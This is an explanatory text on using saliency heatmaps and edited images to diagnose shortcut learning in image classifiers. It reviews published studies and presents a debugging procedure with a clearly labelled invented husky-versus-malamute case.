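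## Using regions to find out why a classifier fails

Someone who maintains a classifier wants to find mistakes that it will repeat on thousands of images, whereas a doctor uses a circled region to judge one image. These mistakes often come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations that matter. In Müller's review, heatmaps helped people most consistently with this kind of task. In the best-known cases, though, the shortcut was something distinct that anyone could recognize once a heatmap highlighted it. Heatmaps have done worse in experiments with faults that were harder to see or that nobody was looking for.

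### Snow, a photographer's tag and X-ray markers

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people would notice. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

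They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students answered questions about the classifier, then saw the same photographs with the segments that LIME had picked out, and answered again:

| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
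| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it could come from seeing the photographs twice, because no group saw them a second time without the highlights. The fault was also easy to guess, since both mistakes suggested the background was responsible and twelve students had thought of it before they saw any explanation.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a fault that nobody had planted. The paper examines two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older Fisher vector classifier, which summarizes small patterns of brightness statistically. Their average precision on horses was almost the same, at 81.6% and 80.5%. But layer-wise relevance propagation heatmaps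 showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied on the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's tag at the bottom, which had gone unnoticed although the collection was a widely used benchmark.

The heatmap suggested that the older classifier relied on the tag, and tests with edited pictures confirmed this. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag from the horse picture hardly changed the network's output.

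DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had reason to expect a shortcut before they computed any heatmaps. Several published COVID-19 detectors had learned from X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way and found that the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

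The researchers made their heatmaps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the image edges, the diaphragm and the markers that show which side of the body is which. These markers differed in style between the two sources. To test the markers' influence, they swapped those of an infected and an uninfected patient and measured the change in the log odds of COVID-19, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. The log odds rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the infected patient, dividing the odds by about 280.

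Pasting anything into an X-ray might change the output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By their significance calculation, none lowered the infected patient's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the uninfected patient's score more. This comparison makes the result convincing for these two images, but one pair is too few to establish how often markers determine the diagnosis.

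DeGrave and colleagues also used a method that shows how images differ as well as where. They trained an image generator to make uninfected patients' X-rays resemble those of infected patients, and vice versa. The generator changed how clear the lungs looked, a real sign of disease, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The detectors usually gave the altered X-rays the opposite label, so they relied on at least some of these changes.

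### Testing heatmaps on planted faults

Published successes don't show how often heatmaps miss a shortcut, because nobody writes a case study about a shortcut they haven't discovered. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault, because they then know what a correct explanation should reveal.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto a sky and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. It classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, so it had learned to rely on the background. The researchers compared heatmaps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked only the background. On the structural similarity index, where 1 means identical, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, SmoothGrad with squared values and a related method based on variance, scored below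 0.1, although both had done well in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against a second reference map, but part of this agreement arose because the researchers had weighted the map by each method's own heatmap of the empty background. The experiment shows that most heatmaps give considerable importance to a background that the network uses. It is weaker evidence about whether someone would recognize the fault.

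Heatmaps were no help in detecting a different fault, mislabelled training pictures. The researchers swapped 10% of the labels, then compared heatmaps of the same picture from two networks, one that had learned the correct label and one that had learned the wrong label. The maps looked much alike, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. This is unsurprising, because a network that has learned to label a particular dog a bird may still rely on the part of the picture that shows the dog.

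In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With two of the three heatmap methods, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third method, it was 3 for both. Most people noticed that the heatmaps of the classifier that relied on backgrounds highlighted unexpected places, but some recommended it anyway. The testers rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because they saw wrong labels.

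Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't know which fault to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of pictures. To confirm that a network had learned the fault, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how many switched:

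$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{label is } j \text{ after adding the fault} \mid \text{label was not } j \text{ before}),$$

where $j$ is the class with the planted fault. They called a network faulty if this score was above 0.85 and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and every fault. The table gives their similarity scores for heatmaps of hand X-rays with the planted tag:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
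|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged X-ray, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged X-ray, against a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against normal network, X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The numbers in the first two rows should be far apart, but the maps resembled a map of the tag even when the network ignored it. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude that a sound network was faulty. The last row represents a user who has only pictures without the tag. A high number there means that the faulty network's maps look normal, as they did with guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, the maps of the two networks were only weakly similar. But the table doesn't show how much the maps of two normal networks would differ, and a difference alone wouldn't give the user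 reason to suspect a tag.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can't reliably reveal an unknown fault and struggle with the blurred background even when the user knows about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the first conclusion in its subtitle, which says some explanations may work for unknown faults.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. People who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave normal classifiers a median rating of 4 out of 5 and faulty ones 3, and these medians were the same for the participants who knew which faults to look for and those who didn't. Without any explanation, the median for faulty classifiers was 4. The heatmaps apparently made people warier without leading them to reject a faulty classifier. The median for faulty classifiers was 2 only among people who knew what to look for and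 had results from TCAV, which measures the influence of a concept chosen in advance.

Other experiments with planted faults had similar results. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, altered datasets so that they knew which features a model had to use, and found several deficiencies in heatmaps and attention maps. Adebayo and colleagues reported that the methods they tested were ineffective for faults that people can't easily see. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, found that some methods are more likely than others to mark features that matter little to the model.

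Casper and colleagues (2023) tested 16 heatmap methods on networks with a trojan, a planted response to a small pattern called a trigger. They measured the average distance between each heatmap and a correct map, which has a value of 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank map. The exception came from the 2013 paper in which Zeiler and Fergus introduced the sliding grey square.

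A map that scores worse than a blank one can still be useful. Suppose the trigger covers 1% of the picture. A blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels, so its average error is 0.01. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but has a faint value of 0.05 everywhere else has an average error of 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Its error is five times higher, yet it would clearly show a viewer where the trigger is. However, beating the blank map is not a high standard, since marking just one pixel of the trigger and nothing else would be enough.

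### Highlighting a watermark that predicts nothing

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested directly whether a heatmap can be used to distinguish a shortcut from a harmless mark. They made three datasets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded dataset, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In the balanced dataset, half of each had one. The third dataset had no watermarks. For each dataset, they trained small convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five random starts per split.

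The table gives the networks' AUROC on new pictures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat picture. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training data | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

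The networks trained on confounded data did best when the watermark predicted the animal, but dropped from 0.92 to 0.79 when it didn't. Unlike the networks trained on balanced data, they had learned a shortcut. Heatmaps that reveal what a network has learned should therefore give the watermark much more importance for the networks trained on confounded data.

Clark and colleagues measured this with the ratio

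$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area}}{\text{average importance of a pixel in the whole picture}}.$$

They computed the ratio for every test picture with and without the watermark, using deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation), integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio ($R^2$), depending on the method. Whether the training data was confounded or balanced explained at most 3%.

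When the researchers included the networks that had never seen a watermark, the training data explained more of the variation, between 8% and 31%, because those networks' heatmaps gave the watermark the most importance of all. Watermarked pictures also had higher ratios when the researchers used an edge detector or raw pixel brightness instead of a network's heatmap. Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mainly reflect how conspicuous something is in the picture, and that researchers should re-examine earlier successes, including the horse tag.

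A further test used the same pictures, stored with the brightness scale reversed so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. So did integrated gradients for networks trained on watermarked pictures. The baseline of zero helps explain the result for integrated gradients, because it gives little importance to pixels with values near zero.

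The study is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark does not prove the classifier relies on a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that the heatmaps were unfaithful, because a network can respond to a watermark that predicts nothing. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark affected them, and a faithful map might well highlight it.

The design also limits the conclusion. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which hides whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". They used one type of network and each method's default settings, and didn't test Grad-CAM or any method that covers parts of the picture, so the result may not apply to those. In the horse example, relevance propagation gave different maps for two classifiers given the same tagged picture, which conspicuousness alone can't explain. But Lapuschkin and colleagues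 used different propagation rules for the two classifiers, so part of that difference may come from the method, and the edits remain the better evidence.

### Pixels that help without predicting anything

A network trained on balanced data may classify better by using the watermark, which can act as a suppressor. A suppressor is a feature that does not predict the label by itself but helps the classifier remove a disturbance from a feature that does.

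Suppose a watermark of unknown strength $w$ brightens two pixels. The first is on the animal's ear and has a brightness of its own, $s$, which differs between dogs and cats. The second is on a black background. Their values are

$$x_1 = s + w, \qquad x_2 = w.$$

The first pixel is $x_1 = s + w$ and the second is $x_2 = w$, where $s$ comes from the animal and $w$ from a watermark. The best "dog" score is $x_1 - x_2 = s$, because the subtraction removes the watermark. With $s = 0.3$ and $w = 0.5$, the pixels are 0.8 and 0.5 and the score is 0.3. Integrated gradients with a black baseline attributes 0.8 to the first pixel and −0.5 to the second. Covering the second pixel with black raises the score to 0.8. Both methods correctly show that the classifier uses the second pixel, although that pixel contains no information about the animal.

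Removing the watermark from both pixels leaves the score at 0.3. If the classifier had treated the watermark as a sign of a dog, the score would have fallen. Cleanly removing the whole feature can therefore distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut even when a heatmap, or a grey patch over part of the feature, can't. Clark and colleagues point out that "correcting" a network that uses a watermark as a suppressor is unnecessary and could lower its accuracy.

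### Grouping heatmaps across many pictures

One strange heatmap may be an accident, but a hundred that are strange in the same way suggest a rule. Lapuschkin and colleagues built a tool called SpRAy, short for spectral relevance analysis, to find such patterns without having a person study every map. It computes heatmaps for all pictures of a class, shrinks them to the same size and links each map to the ones most like it. In a table $W$, the entry for two maps is 1 if they are linked and 0 otherwise. If $D$ is a diagonal table with each map's number of links, the software calculates the eigenvalues of

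$$L = D - W.$$

The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Suppose there are four heatmaps. Two highlight a sled and are linked to each other, and two highlight a dog's face and are linked to each other. Then

$$L = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, which indicates two groups. Real groups overlap, so the software looks for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. A person then examines each group and decides what its maps have in common.

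For the older classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups: a horse with a rider, hurdles and other equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. The researchers already knew about the tag, but SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network that they had missed when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The network needed square pictures, so the software had filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, these strips were mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use them. Changing the filling method strongly affected the network's output.

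This is better evidence than the husky experiment that regions can expose a fault nobody suspects. But the strips were in a fixed place, which helps a tool that compares maps by position. If a sled could appear anywhere in the picture, the tool might not group the maps that highlight it. One can also cut out the highlighted areas and sort them by what they show.

A simpler statistic helps to decide which classes to inspect first. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive importance of pixels outside an object's box by the average inside it. A high ratio means that, according to the heatmap, the classifier relies heavily on the surroundings. The older classifier, for example, recognized boats largely by the water and labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

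### A procedure for testing a suspected shortcut

Together, these experiments suggest using heatmaps to find candidates and edited pictures to test them:

1. **Collect errors.** Use pictures from a new source if possible, because test pictures from the original source may contain the same shortcut. Keep some correct predictions for comparison.
2. **Compute regions with two unlike methods,** such as Grad-CAM and a sliding patch. Two gradient methods could easily share a weakness. Explain the label that the shortcut is supposed to favour.
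3. **Group the regions** by position and by content, and check whether the same groups appear among the correct predictions.
4. **State a hypothesis** that names the feature and the direction of its effect, such as "a sled raises the husky score".
5. **Edit the feature in and out.** Make equally large edits elsewhere, or with an unrelated object, to measure the effect of the editing itself.
6. **Compare with a control model,** a network of the same design trained on data in which the feature doesn't predict the label.
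7. **Retrain** after correcting the data.
8. **Retest** on pictures that played no part in the diagnosis, with separate results for pictures with and without the feature.

Using more than one method to highlight regions can reveal more possible causes of failure. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, while finer gradient maps also highlighted heart monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. The classifier might be using the wires as a shortcut, or the maps might highlight them only because they have sharp edges. Editing the wires out of the images and checking whether the predictions change would help to show which is true.

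Features that the heatmaps leave blank are also worth editing if there is another reason to suspect them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for methods such as integrated gradients, a pixel with zero importance can still affect the output.

### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier was trained to tell huskies from malamutes using 5,000 photographs of each breed. A sled appears in 2,000 of the husky photographs but only 250 of the malamute ones. The classifier's accuracy on test photographs from the same source is 93%.

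The classifier's owner collects 1,000 photographs from races and kennels, 500 of huskies and 500 of malamutes. Half of the photographs of each breed contain a sled. The classifier gets 152 wrong. It labels 120 malamutes "husky", and 108 of these photographs contain a sled. It labels 32 huskies "malamute", and 30 of these photographs have no sled.

The owner runs Grad-CAM and a sliding patch on all the errors. Both methods highlight the sled in 81 of the 120 images of mislabelled malamutes. For the mislabelled huskies, the maps highlight various parts of the dogs and form no clear group. The owner hypothesises that a sled of any colour raises the husky score.

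Erasing the sled and filling the gap with snow changes the label to "malamute" in 71 of the 108 photographs. Erasing an equally large area elsewhere changes it in only five. The owner then takes 200 malamute photographs without sleds and pastes various objects into them. The classifier and a control network both labelled all 200 correctly before the edits. The control network learned from 3,250 photographs of each breed, 250 of them with a sled.

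| Object pasted into the photograph | Labelled "husky" by the original classifier | Labelled "husky" by the control |
|---|---|---|
| Red sled | 62% | 6% |
| Blue sled | 58% | 5% |
| Rock of the same size | 5% | 4% |

The rock shows that pasting alone has little effect, and the blue sled shows that colour matters little. In Adebayo and colleagues' terms, the classifier has a spurious score of 0.62 for the red sled, which is too low for their definition of a faulty network but high enough to cause many mistakes. Grad-CAM highlights the sled in 90 of the 200 photographs with a red sled for the original classifier and in 64 for the control, so the heatmaps alone would have left the owner unsure which network had the fault.

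The owner replaces 1,750 of the malamute training photographs with new ones that contain sleds, so that sleds are now equally common for both breeds, and retrains the classifier. On another 1,000 photographs, with sleds in half of the photographs of each breed, accuracy is:

| Photographs | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Malamutes with a sled | 57% | 88% |
| Malamutes without a sled | 95% | 92% |
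| Huskies with a sled | 99% | 92% |
| Huskies without a sled | 88% | 91% |
| All four groups | 85% | 91% |

After retraining, accuracy on test photographs from the original source falls from 93% to 92%. The shortcut had helped on those photographs because most of the dogs with sleds were huskies. The retrained classifier would therefore seem slightly worse to someone who looked only at this accuracy.

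Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same thing in a real test with text. A classifier that sorted online posts as about Christianity or atheism was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages. After the researchers removed many words that had little to do with the subject, such as names and header text, and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the posts but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

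The retrained dog classifier still gets 12% of malamutes with sleds wrong, so the sled may not be the only cause. The owner might have noticed the sleds without heatmaps, by laying the 108 photographs side by side. Heatmaps are more useful when the feature is small or when people tend to ignore it, as they did with the tag on the horse pictures.

### Faults the procedure will miss

When a classifier relies on a property of the whole picture, such as brightness, there is no particular region to circle. In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures in a training set and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this set had an AUROC of 0.97 on pictures altered in the same way, but only 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the label. The researchers split each picture into hue, lightness and saturation and measured how much importance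 each explanation method gave to lightness. For four of the five methods, that importance depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, regardless of what the network had learned. Brightening or darkening whole pictures would reveal the fault, but only if someone thought to try it.

A heatmap also can't mark something that is missing from an image. In the invented case, the classifier may have called the mislabelled huskies malamutes partly because there was no sled. The owner found this half of the fault only by counting how many of the mistakes had no sled.

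Some shortcuts cause few errors because they also work in the new pictures. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, even in images from other hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both the training images and a new hospital's images, a detector can use it and still pass a test at that hospital. Collecting errors won't expose such a shortcut, but comparing the detector's accuracy for men and women, or for the two X-ray directions, could, if the hospital recorded this information.

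A trojan is even harder to find. If none of the collected images contain its trigger, it causes no errors to group, and a heatmap has no trigger to highlight. Adding the trigger to an image would reveal the trojan immediately, but only if someone already knew what the trigger looked like.
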